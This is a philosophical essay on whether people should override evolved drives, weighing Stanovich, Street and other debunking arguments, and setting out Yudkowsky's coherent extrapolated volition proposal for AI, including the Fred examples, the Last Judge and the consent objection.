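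The lack of an inner self seems less damaging to the override view. A country can reform its laws without a single ruler directing the reform, and some processes in a brain can change others. But without an inner self, it is harder to say which processes belong to the person. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't has both desires, and saying that the craving belongs to her genes and the wish to her doesn't explain why the wish should override the craving.

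### Harmful ideas in the reflecting mind

Memes spread when people copy them from one another, and they can spread without benefiting the people who hold them. Prospect's reviewer mentions advertising that persuades people to pay double for a brand when a cheaper product is just as good, and religious teachings that include resistance to criticism. Stanovich titled his chapter on the subject "From the Clutches of the Genes into the Clutches of the Memes".

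People get many of the standards they reason with from their culture, so bad memes can mislead the analytic system itself. Walter points out that people don't overcome the Linda problem just by thinking harder. They need better tools for reasoning, which they can get from a class in probability. A bad upbringing can also give people worse tools.

Stanovich discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty because he grew up among people who considered this theft. Huck's sympathy is an automatic response, and the principle that makes him feel guilty comes from his culture. If principles always overruled feelings, Huck would turn Jim in. Stanovich thinks Huck should follow his sympathy, and explains that Huck had absorbed the principle without reflecting on it. Stanovich therefore wants people to reflect on the ideas they reason with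 as well, rather than always let reasoning override feeling.

This explanation fits Huck better than it fits the educated men who defended slavery in books and speeches. They had thought about their principles at length, and more of the same thinking might only have made them more confident. Stanovich admits that reflection can go wrong in this way. The LessWrong post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a passage from his later book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* that borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of a boat that sailors must repair at sea. They can stand on some planks while they replace others, but Stanovich warns that they "might choose to stand on a rotten plank". He adds that nothing in Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires protects those desires from harmful memes.

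### Rational integration

Stanovich aims for what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration. The abstract of Stanovich's paper *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008) defines it as consistency between first-order and second-order preferences. A smoker who would prefer not to want cigarettes lacks this consistency. She could achieve it either by losing the craving or by ceasing to mind it, and consistency alone doesn't determine which she should choose. *Rebelling against our genes*, a 2007 review on the Bayesian Investor blog, praises Stanovich for explaining why there is no easy rule for deciding which desire deserves priority.

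*Stanovich on CEV* adds that people can be wrong about their second-order desires. The smoker may believe that it is good to disapprove of smoking without wishing that she didn't want to smoke. The post suggests that she ask whether smoking is bad. This helps when a conflict depends on a mistaken belief, but a smoker who knows the risks exactly still has to decide how much pleasure now is worth a shorter life.

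A person also has to want to examine her desires. Stanovich's paper separates the ability to form second-order preferences from the motive to criticize one's own desires. A clever person with little of that motive could therefore go through life without questioning any of her drives.

People who keep examining their desires may never finish. Blackmore describes the process as bootstrapping, in which people rearrange their goals without any neutral standpoint from which to evaluate them. Clark notes that, according to Stanovich, the process won't necessarily reach a stable conclusion. A person can live with that, since giving up smoking this year and reconsidering her ambitions next year may both be improvements. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what that person would want once she had finished reflecting.

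### Four meanings of override

Whether Stanovich's view conflicts with the godshatter view depends on what "overriding" means. It can mean any of these:

- **Refusing the genes' interest:** acting in a way that spreads fewer copies of one's genes.
- **Correcting a misfire:** resisting a drive that has bad results because conditions have changed.
- **Disowning a drive:** resisting or changing a drive because one doesn't want to have it.
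- **Rejecting a drive for its origin:** dismissing a drive because natural selection produced it.

Couples who use contraception act against their genes' interest, but if fitness was never a human value, as *Thou Art Godshatter* argues, people lose nothing they value by ignoring it. The couples aren't even overriding an evolved drive, since they are acting on their desire for sex. Stanovich finds it horrifying that humans are survival machines and looks for an escape, whereas Yudkowsky's godshatter view implies that they have nothing to escape from.

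Calling a drive's effect a misfire requires a standard. If the standard is fitness, sex with a condom and adopting a stranger's child are both misfires, yet hardly anyone thinks people should correct them. Eating too much chocolate is a problem because people care about their health. Correcting misfires is compatible with the godshatter view as long as the standard comes from other things people value. Yudkowsky is willing to have his own biochemistry altered, which would be a correction of this sort.

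Sometimes it is unclear whether people should correct a drive or the conditions that provoke it. Yudkowsky suggests that teenagers rebel because school keeps physically adult people in a position their brains treat as low status in a tribe. He recalls deciding as a young man that such feelings were a distortion he should compensate for or switch off. A reader asked whether he had considered that the feelings were fine and society was distorted.

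The godshatter view allows people to disown a drive if they judge it by their other values, as when a man's love for his brother makes him ashamed of his anger. It would not allow an appeal to pure reason that owed nothing to human nature. Stanovich agrees with Yudkowsky on this point. He denies that anyone has a neutral standpoint, even when using the analytic system to judge a drive, and compares people to sailors who must repair their ship at sea.

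Yudkowsky and Stanovich may still disagree about how much authority reflection has. In a 2008 exchange, a reader named Caledonian told Yudkowsky that people have deeper and shallower goals, and can rebel against the shallow ones only when the deep ones require it. Yudkowsky answered that the whole mind judges each of its parts, and that he saw no ordering in which some parts override others. Stanovich seems to give reflection a more special role. Huck's case supports Yudkowsky, because Huck was right to follow his sympathy over the principle that condemned it. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving better supports Stanovich. A compromise, which the godshatter view can easily accept, is to treat a second-order desire as one more preference for a person to weigh, without the power to override the rest.

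Rejecting a drive because selection produced it conflicts with the godshatter view, which recommends keeping many such drives. *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* includes steadfast friends, true altruists and artists who sacrifice themselves for their art among the things selection produced. Selection also produced the ability to reason. Someone who rejected everything it produced would have no values left to use in choosing new ones.

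Stanovich's argument doesn't require people to do this, though his language about escaping "the clutches of the selfish replicators" can suggest that he wants them to. He asks whether a drive benefits the person who has it, and uses evolutionary history to work out where drives are likely to cause trouble. A craving for sugar deserves suspicion because food is no longer scarce, but the same reasoning gives no grounds for suspecting a father's love. The Bayesian Investor reviewer had hoped for an ambitious plan to free people completely from their genes, but found mostly modest advice, such as preferring scientific methods to gut reactions when the two conflict.

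A drive's origin can thus be a reason to check it without being a reason to discard it. Anyone who rejects revenge or favouring one's own group because those drives evolved needs to explain why the same origin doesn't count against loving one's children.

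## Does an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

Learning where a belief came from can be a good reason to give it up. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill that makes people believe this. Your belief could still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there). But the pill would have given you the belief whether or not it was true, so you have no good reason to hold it until you check.

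In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the part of the pill. Take the belief that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers:

1. Natural selection shaped this belief.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth. It would have favoured the belief whether or not the belief was correct.
3. So people are not justified in holding the belief, unless something else supports it.

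Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality* that this conclusion is about justification, not truth. The history of the belief can take away people's grounds for thinking that parents owe their children something special, but it can't show that the belief is false.

### Did selection shape the value?

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs the argument at all human values. She begins with judgements common across cultures, such as that people have reason to do what helps them survive, and that they should help their families and return favours. She contrasts these with judgements people could in principle make, such as that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, or that altruists deserve punishment. Hardly anyone thinks this way, and creatures who did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to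 feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them, although they can't put this into words.

Street thinks that selection shaped human moral judgements indirectly. It shaped simpler tendencies, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and human judgements grew out of these under the influence of culture and reflection. Different tendencies would have led to different judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill other men's infants, and the infants' mothers might not hold it against them.

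This is convincing about human values in general. Debunkers who attack only some values have to show that selection produced those values and not others, which is harder because people also learn values. Kahane notes that writers' opinions on which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the views they already held. He is equally suspicious of speculative stories about how a belief evolved and confident claims that a belief couldn't have evolved.

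### Does selection track moral truth?

Street compares two explanations of why parents think they should care for their children. On the tracking account, the judgement is true, and ancestors who could recognize such truths survived better, much as animals with good eyesight do. On what she calls the adaptive link account, parents who made the judgement looked after their children, so more of those children survived. The judgement connects a situation to a useful response, a little like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface.

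The adaptive link account is simpler because it does not need moral truths. It also explains more, including the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. People who consider this tendency wrong cannot explain it as the recognition of a moral truth. It is also unclear how missing a moral truth would have harmed anyone's ancestors. An animal that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but most animals lose nothing by failing to detect electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies.

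Philosophers who think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact have a better reply. If what is good for people is whatever keeps them healthy and on good terms with each other, for example, their ancestors had good reason to notice it. Street thinks this only postpones the problem, since people would still have to know which natural facts are the moral ones, and selection shaped their opinions about that too. Artiga (2015) also defends the tracking account in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, arguing that the three main objections to it all fail.

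Street compares relying on evolved values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She doubts that reasoning can correct the course as a compass would, because people can test a moral judgement only against the facts and their other moral judgements, and selection influenced those judgements too. She likens this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Her view is a more pessimistic version of Stanovich's worry about sailors who stand on a rotten plank.

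### Does it follow that the value is unjustified?

A belief that selection shaped without tracking the truth may be more defensible than the pill example suggests. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and Kahane explains Skarsaune's reply using pain. Avoiding pain helped people survive, so selection led them to believe that pain is bad. If pain really is bad, that belief is true even though selection wasn't tracking the truth. If it isn't, people are badly mistaken, but that possibility would be just as worrying without evolution. Skarsaune concludes that evolution adds nothing to the doubts people already had about moral knowledge.

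You could say the same about the pill, though. If baobabs are native to Australia, the pill gave you a true belief, but that doesn't entitle you to keep it. Skarsaune's reply succeeds only if people may assume that pain is bad when they defend that belief. Some philosophers think they may, because nobody could show that eyesight or arithmetic is reliable without relying on some beliefs based on it.

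*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, describes a related objection. If Street's argument shows that reasons for action depend on people's attitudes, it seems to show the same about reasons for belief, which the objectors call "crazy talk". Dale and Saad add that when an argument threatens a very large share of someone's beliefs, rejecting the argument may be more reasonable than giving up the beliefs. A person who is surer that torture is bad than of any theory about how moral knowledge works can sensibly reject the argument.

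### Street's conclusion and the godshatter view

According to Dale and Saad, Joyce argued in 2006 that moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved because it helped people cooperate. This explanation of why people have moral values does not involve moral truths, and he concluded that the values lack justification.

Street, by contrast, finds it far-fetched that most human values are mistaken. She thinks the only people who have to accept that conclusion are those who regard moral truths as stance-independent, meaning true whatever anyone's attitudes are. She prefers a stance-dependent view, on which moral truths rest on someone's attitudes. In the version she sketches, a man who thinks he should treat outsiders worse is wrong if he would abandon that judgement after testing all his judgements against one another and against the facts. So people can still make moral mistakes by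 the standard their own attitudes set.

On this view, selection shaped people's attitudes, and those attitudes determine what is valuable for them, so it is no coincidence that people value what is valuable for them. Dale and Saad compare value to etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners could show that everyone is wrong about them, because people's attitudes determine what counts as good manners.

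This comes close to the godshatter view. Street and Yudkowsky both start from the attitudes people have, whatever caused them, and neither thinks a person can judge from outside all of them. But Street explains what makes a value judgement true and leaves open which drives anyone should keep. If a person's considered attitudes favoured revenge, Street would have to grant that the person had reason to take it. Yudkowsky also approves of the particular things humans have come to love.

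Someone may want to say that killing infants would be bad even if humans had evolved like lions. They could do this by using "bad" to mean whatever humans, with their actual attitudes, would condemn. Street points out that other creatures could define their own word in the same way. Humans and lion-like people would then mean different things by their words, and neither could accuse the other of a mistake.

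### Debunking some values and sparing others

Other philosophers use evolution to choose between values. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it equally rational to hold that each person should pursue only their own good and that everyone's good matters equally, and he could not decide between these principles when they conflicted. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, the utilitarian philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution resolves the conflict in favour of impartiality.

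They think natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why anyone believes in universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. They attribute that belief to reason. The ability to reason helped human ancestors survive, but it also lets people grasp truths that don't help them survive.

Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, traces part of this argument to Sidgwick's reply to Darwin. Darwin had suggested that if humans had resembled bees, they would think mothers ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick answered that Darwin's example might cast doubt on common-sense rules, but not on a principle as abstract as universal benevolence.

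The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene makes a similar case against some deontological intuitions, which are intuitions that certain acts, such as killing one person to save five, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Dale and Saad list other targets for this kind of argument, including the belief in retribution and the preference for one's own species.

These selective arguments would considerably strengthen the override view. A father's love for his daughter usually passes Stanovich's test of whether a drive benefits the person who has it. But even if he feels strongly that he owes her more than he owes a stranger's child, de Lazari-Radek and Singer don't accept the strength of that feeling as evidence that he does. They think he needs some other justification, and that if he can't find one, he should let impartial reasoning overrule the feeling.

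### Do the spared values escape?

Crisp doubts that evolutionary arguments favour universal benevolence over egoism. He expects selection to produce people who care about their relatives as well as themselves, which makes pure egoism as hard to explain by selection as pure impartiality. Egoists can also claim to have discovered their principle by reason. Kahane adds that complete egoists would have fared badly in the small communities of human ancestors, so evolution may better explain why most people reject egoism. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, also attacks the evolutionary case against egoism and against parts of common-sense morality.

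Crisp has since become more doubtful about egoism himself. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others without caring whose good it is. The wasteful ones seem less rational to him. He also now takes more seriously the Buddhist idea that no self lasts through a person's life, which would make it hard to say whose interests an egoist is protecting. These may be good reasons to reject egoism, but they don't depend on how self-interest evolved.

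Kahane's main objection is harder to answer, because he grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains partiality and can't explain universal benevolence. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. People can't apply it without further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Street remarks that a creature that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking would have left few descendants.

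De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't easily deny this explanation. A tendency to put one's own good first would not have affected behaviour unless people had some view of what their own good was. If selection favoured partiality, it must also have favoured beliefs about pain, pleasure and death.

If an evolutionary origin discredits a mother's partiality to her son, it also discredits her belief that his suffering is bad. The views of a good life most likely to survive this argument would be unusual ones, such as ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or celibate communion with God. Kahane expects de Lazari-Radek and Singer to reject such a theory, as he would.

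They reply that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, no theory gains an advantage over the others. Kahane compares this to followers of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they admire him only because they were brainwashed, they should doubt that he is great at all rather than resume arguing about why.

They could also say that reason confirms that suffering is bad, whatever first made people think so, but the mother can say the same about her partiality. If they instead accept that moral truths depend on attitudes, as Street does, the evolutionary argument no longer undermines either the belief about suffering or the mother's partiality.

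Street argues that even the badness of pain depends on an attitude, although pain may seem to be a special case because anyone in pain can feel how bad it is. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. He still has reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to see why the sensation itself should give him a reason to end it. On her view, the badness of pain is fairly secure because people in pain do dislike it, but this doesn't help anyone who wants that badness to be independent of all attitudes.

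Kahane's dilemma therefore seems right, and it means that people can't use evolutionary origin alone to decide which drives to overrule.

### Off course by what standard?

In Street's analogy, the boat is off course only because someone wanted to reach Bermuda. Someone who holds the godshatter view can ask debunkers what values humans should have had instead. A mother who loves her son isn't trying and failing to have some other attitude. If she has no reason to care about fitness, and no moral truth exists apart from human attitudes, then selection hasn't diverted her from anything she was aiming for.

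The debunker can answer that many people do believe in a standard that human attitudes could fail to meet, since they think slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. These people need to explain how their attitudes came to match that standard. The godshatter reply works best for people who are willing to give up that belief.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a definition of human values based on evolutionary science. The definition would include a "theory of errors" covering cases where people face conditions unlike those their ancestors faced. But couples who use contraception also face such conditions, and most of them aren't making a mistake.

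A person's own reflection is a better standard for judging a value. Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary evidence can undermine a value even if morality depends entirely on attitudes. Suppose that moral truths are whatever people would accept after reflecting in a certain way with full information, and that a woman believes wasting food is always wrong. If certain facts about evolution would lead her to drop this belief after such reflection, then evidence for those facts is evidence that her belief is false.

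Dale and Saad don't say what the facts might be. The woman might, for example, feel guilty about throwing away spoiled leftovers, and then learn that the feeling is a relic of times when food was scarce. She might decide that waste is wrong only when somebody else goes hungry because of it. Another person could learn the same history and still think that waste is always wrong, because he regards it as disrespectful to the people who grew the food. The history counts against her belief and not his because they respond to it differently.

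This also suggests how the origin of revenge could count against it when the origin of parental love does not. A father who learns why parental love evolved usually goes on loving his daughter. But a man who thinks he has a duty to take revenge may feel less bound by it once he suspects that his sense of duty only helped his ancestors deter rivals.

The view's results depend on what counts as reflection. Someone who broods for long enough on the evolution of friendship might become gloomy and stop caring about his friends without finding any reason to. On the simplest version of the view, this would mean friendship was never valuable for him. Anyone who finds that absurd needs a stricter account of good reflection, and will probably rely on some existing values to write it.

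Dale and Saad also raise a problem for people who hope that a stance-dependent view will protect their values from debunking. Its defenders usually think the view is correct whatever anyone's attitudes are. Evolution may also have influenced opinions about whether the view is correct, so a debunker can ask why anyone should trust those opinions.

### Lewis on people who reject every inherited value

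In *The Abolition of Man*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in a 2024 essay, C. S. Lewis imagines a future generation with the power to decide what all later generations will value. The few people who hold this power, whom he calls the conditioners, accept no inherited value as binding. They no longer believe in the Tao, Lewis's name for objective moral law, and they treat conscience as one more natural phenomenon to engineer.

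Lewis expects the conditioners to fall back on their basest impulses, especially the desire for their own pleasure. Someone may value honour because he thinks it deserves to be valued, and he may value it less if he decides that nothing objectively deserves anything. A craving for pleasure doesn't depend on such a belief, so it remains when the other values have gone. If Lewis is right, people who discard every value they inherited end up obeying their crudest evolved drives.

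Lewis also denies that instinct could replace the Tao, because having an instinct doesn't imply that one should follow it. Carlsmith notes that the same objection would apply to Yudkowsky's "volition".

Lewis's prediction seems too pessimistic, because people often keep caring about things after they stop believing those things are objectively valuable. Yudkowsky, for example, doesn't believe in the Tao but still praises love and friendship.

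Carlsmith doesn't think the prediction is central to Lewis's case. He thinks Lewis would object even to conditioners who remained honest and kind, if they saw these values as merely their own preferences. They would be imposing their will on later generations without recognizing any standard that applied to both groups.

Carlsmith criticizes Lewis for not seriously facing the possibility that no objective morality exists, but he is less confident than many writers on LessWrong that none does. He thinks the strongest objection to objective morality is that people seem to have no way of knowing about it, which is close to Street's argument. But he also thinks similar puzzles arise about mathematics and consciousness. He wants people to remain able to notice an objective morality if one exists. That would be difficult if they had already dismissed every moral intuition that has an evolutionary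 history.

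## What coherent extrapolated volition does with a person's desires

Letting a person's own reflection decide which drives should guide them requires specifying what counts as reflection, which Yudkowsky tried to do in his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In what he calls poetic terms, CEV is what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had grown up further together. An AI following CEV would act only where these extrapolated wishes converge and agree, and it would extrapolate and interpret these wishes in the way people themselves wish.

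### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision and says his volition is to have box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong in several ways. Fred will be disappointed and will wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was in it. All of these descriptions are true here, but in other cases only some of them might be. A drug that made Fred delighted with an empty box would prevent the disappointment and the regret, but he still wouldn't have the diamond.

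The Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the real one. To answer other questions, Fred would have to change much more. He is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, so he would need years of education before he could say how to program a superintelligence. Today's Fred might not recognize the man who finally answered. Even so, his current wishes bear on the question, because he wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen one.

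To work out someone's volition, the AI would start from a model of their mind, perhaps based on a complete readout of their brain. It would then estimate how they would respond to new knowledge, a year of thinking, or fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic". His paper describes what the dynamic should achieve, not how to program it. He warns that the name doesn't guarantee what a process does, since a programmer could give the same name to one that models a person as a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

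### Knowing more and thinking faster

The boxes illustrate the phrase "knew more". Fred still wants the diamond and loses only his desire for box A, which was a means to getting it. To illustrate "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would still want the banana but would prefer a way of getting it that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

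He stretches "thought faster" to include thinking smarter, for example with more neurons, a far larger change than an extra week of thinking. Learning and thinking more can also change what people want for its own sake, as it might for the woman who feels guilty about spoiled leftovers. But neither knowing more nor thinking faster gives the AI a reason to remove a desire that the person would still have, and still approve of, afterward.

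### Fred's hatred of Steve

An AI following coherent extrapolated volition can set aside a desire that a person has but would rather not have. This is the purpose of the phrase "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong, so the AI would not be helping Fred by killing Steve on his behalf.

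In a harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds the following:

- Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody.
- This wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth.
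- He wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the reason he gives is a rationalization.
- With less hatred he would reject the plan, and would be horrified that he had ever made it.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He doesn't say whether the AI would need all five facts, but some clearly matter more than others. The fact that Fred would reject the plan if he hated Steve less proves little by itself. A father who came to love his sick daughter less might stop wanting to sit up with her, and might even think his earlier devotion foolish, but nobody would conclude that his volition was to leave her by herself. Fred's case is different because, unlike the father, he wants to be rid of the feeling that motivates him.

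Fred's wish to stop hating people also has to persist when he is better informed. If he had it only because he believed in celestial beings, he might lose it on learning the truth and go on hating. His rationalization for the killing matters because it shows which desire led to the decision. If Fred really were trying to protect Steve's victims, he would still have that reason after his hatred had faded, and the AI would have to work out whether he would then consider the killing justified.

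None of the five facts is about where hatred came from. Suppose another Fred has heard all the arguments, knows himself well, and still wants to be a man who hates his enemies. The example gives the AI no reason to leave that desire out of his volition. The desire might still not affect what the AI does, because Steve and many others would oppose it.

Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, Fred's regret after losing his hatred would seem no stranger to them than his regret after opening an empty box. That is plausible if Fred wants to lose his hatred. But unlike learning where the diamond is, losing his hatred changes what he wants, so the AI needs to know that he would welcome the change.

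### Growing up together

People also change through living with one another. A man who spent years among his enemies, for example, might stop wanting revenge on them. Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI's extrapolation should include the ideas and social pressures that make people nicer. The AI should not extrapolate the person Fred would become if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell.

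He might also learn to want it more, since the people around him can draw him into feuds too. Stanovich's worry about harmful memes applies here, because people pick up good and bad ideas in the same conversations. Yudkowsky answers that humanity's extrapolated volition may be to exclude some influences. For example, the AI need not search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. This leaves the choice to people already shaped by other influences.

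### Where people's wishes agree

The steps so far deal with what each person would want. "Converges" and "cohere" concern what the AI should do when it can't predict people's wishes or when those wishes conflict. If humanity's future depends on decisions people have not yet made, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open and wait.

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement from others. It is not a majority vote, so a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. A wish counts for more if people hold it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It should be easier to block coherence than to create it.

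Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to mean that the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that fit together. In a remark quoted on LessWrong's page about CEV, he denies that everyone's wishes will fit together in the end. A person's desire can therefore survive extrapolation and still have no influence on what the AI does, because other people want something else. That person has no reason to give the desire up, and can go on pursuing it without the AI's help.

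### Which desires a person wants to count

Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that a person's volition should include only the desires they would want it to include. The AI would determine whether the person wants a particular desire to count before working out what sort of AI their volition would want. A smoker could presumably exclude her craving at this stage, so second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, have a powerful role early in the process.

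The rule could become circular. If only a wiser Fred should decide which desires count, the AI needs a definition of wisdom before it can find that Fred. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an invented word, "flongy", whose definition you can't settle by asking which one you would choose if you were flongier. The extrapolation therefore has to start from your current self and proceed in steps. It first works out which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then puts the question again to that wiser version of you.

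This avoids the circle, but it makes the starting point important. Two people who begin with different ideas of good judgement might reach different results, even if each step seemed an improvement to the person taking it.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far an extrapolated volition can guide the AI. He calls them ad hoc and expects something more elegant to replace them.

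**Spread** is unpredictability in a person's volition. Your volition about a banana has spread if there is a 30 per cent chance you will want one tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. The wish to be a better person can increase spread, because someone who can't decide what kind of person to become may be uncertain about millions of later choices. The same wish can reduce spread if, for example, you are torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City but a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

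**Muddle** is inconsistency, as when you would not want a banana if you had it but would complain indignantly if you didn't. Fred is muddled about the boxes if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty.

**Distance** depends on how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self and on how firm the steps leading to that volition are.

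| Distance | How the present person would respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | This is their actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree after an explanation | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred does not want to kill Steve |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible | A future self values cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can grasp |

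Yudkowsky thinks that someone who wants to help a friend, Fred, should act only on wishes close to the ones Fred already has, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's true will.

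Yudkowsky applies different rules to a superintelligence. He would see little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that explained why his wish was dangerous, then granted it when he insisted. But an AI that follows people's volitions will sometimes do things they have not agreed to. In late 2026 Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, objected on Liron Shapira's podcast that Yudkowsky had not taken proper account of humanity's consent. Shapira, in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, replies that consent is already part of CEV. This is true in the sense that the extrapolation counts people's wishes about how the AI treats them, but Elmore has a point if consent requires people to agree before anyone starts the AI.

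### Why distant selves can say "stop" more easily than "do this"

An extrapolation that goes far enough may arrive at beings whom people today can't understand. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that such future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

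He therefore wants distance and spread to weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". Preventing one narrow range of futures takes less influence than steering humanity into another, so the AI needs less agreement to prevent one. A mistaken veto is also usually easier to recover from. If distant selves wrongly stop people from removing jealousy from human nature, people can still remove it later, but if they wrongly order its removal, people may no longer want it back.

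Some vetoes would do serious harm, though. Ageing is one of the rules of nature that Yudkowsky would change, and many people would die if that change were mistakenly vetoed. The preference for "stop" is safest when leaving things as they are does little harm.

If spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity might not want anything coherent. He would let the programmers try more than one plausible definition of what people "want", but not force agreement where there is none.

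### A first step that may replace itself

Humanity might not choose to keep CEV. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what solution people want. They might want a different way of extrapolating their volitions, a constitution, or no superintelligence at all. The final phrase of his definition, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", means that the AI can rewrite or replace its procedure accordingly.

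The programmers therefore don't have to get everything right the first time, but their procedure must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions. Different starting definitions could still lead to different end results, each satisfactory by its own standard. Yudkowsky would accept this if people ended up with a good place to live.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the first step from what he calls a Nice Place to Live, a world in which humanity's volition goes on setting a few background rules. Partway through the paper, he says the essay is "already obsolete" because he has been mixing the two up. He keeps CEV but changes the status of some rules, including the one that makes "stop" easier than "do this". He now thinks they belong to the Nice Place to Live, and should be part of the first step only if they don't make it too hard to replace. A rule requiring compromise on every change,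 for example, would be hard to remove because removing it would also require compromise. The protection against strange demands from distant selves is therefore less secure than it first appears.

Yudkowsky considers giving each person's volition control over that person's own life instead. He rejects this as a first step because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not back. It would also be risky for infants. Parents want their six-month-old to become an adult human, but the infant has no such wish, so an AI that extrapolated only what was in the infant's mind might produce a kind of super-infant.

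People's immediate decisions also carry some weight in their volitions, but those decisions can be overridden if a future self would predictably be horrified. As people become wiser, their decisions should come closer to their volitions, until they can simply vote. Nobody has a duty to agree with the AI in the meantime. Yudkowsky says CEV has no moral authority and that he would not feel obliged to change his opinions to match it.

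### The Last Judge

The procedure could work as the programmers designed it and still harm people, for instance if most of humanity turned out to be unkind. Yudkowsky therefore considers appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no. The programmers could likewise refuse to start the AI, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves.

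The judge would have difficulty telling what is terrible from what is only strange, because the judge would be relying on the same present-day reactions that the extrapolation is supposed to correct. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at America in 2000. Some would be horrified that slavery had ended, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He is certain that something in a good future would horrify people today.

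Yudkowsky leaves the question of whether CEV needs a Last Judge to a future theory of how to verify such an AI. If the judge said no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three attempts in all. A team that tried sixteen versions in search of a result it liked would be choosing the outcome itself.

### Yudkowsky's later account

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* contains a later version of the proposal. For an individual, it has three directions of extrapolation:

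- **Knowledge:** the person knows more facts and can better predict the results of their actions.
- **Arguments:** they can consider more arguments and judge whether they are valid.
- **Reflectivity:** they know themselves better and, to some degree, have more self-control.

Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Another person believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. He would change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed him how bitter he is towards people who wear them.

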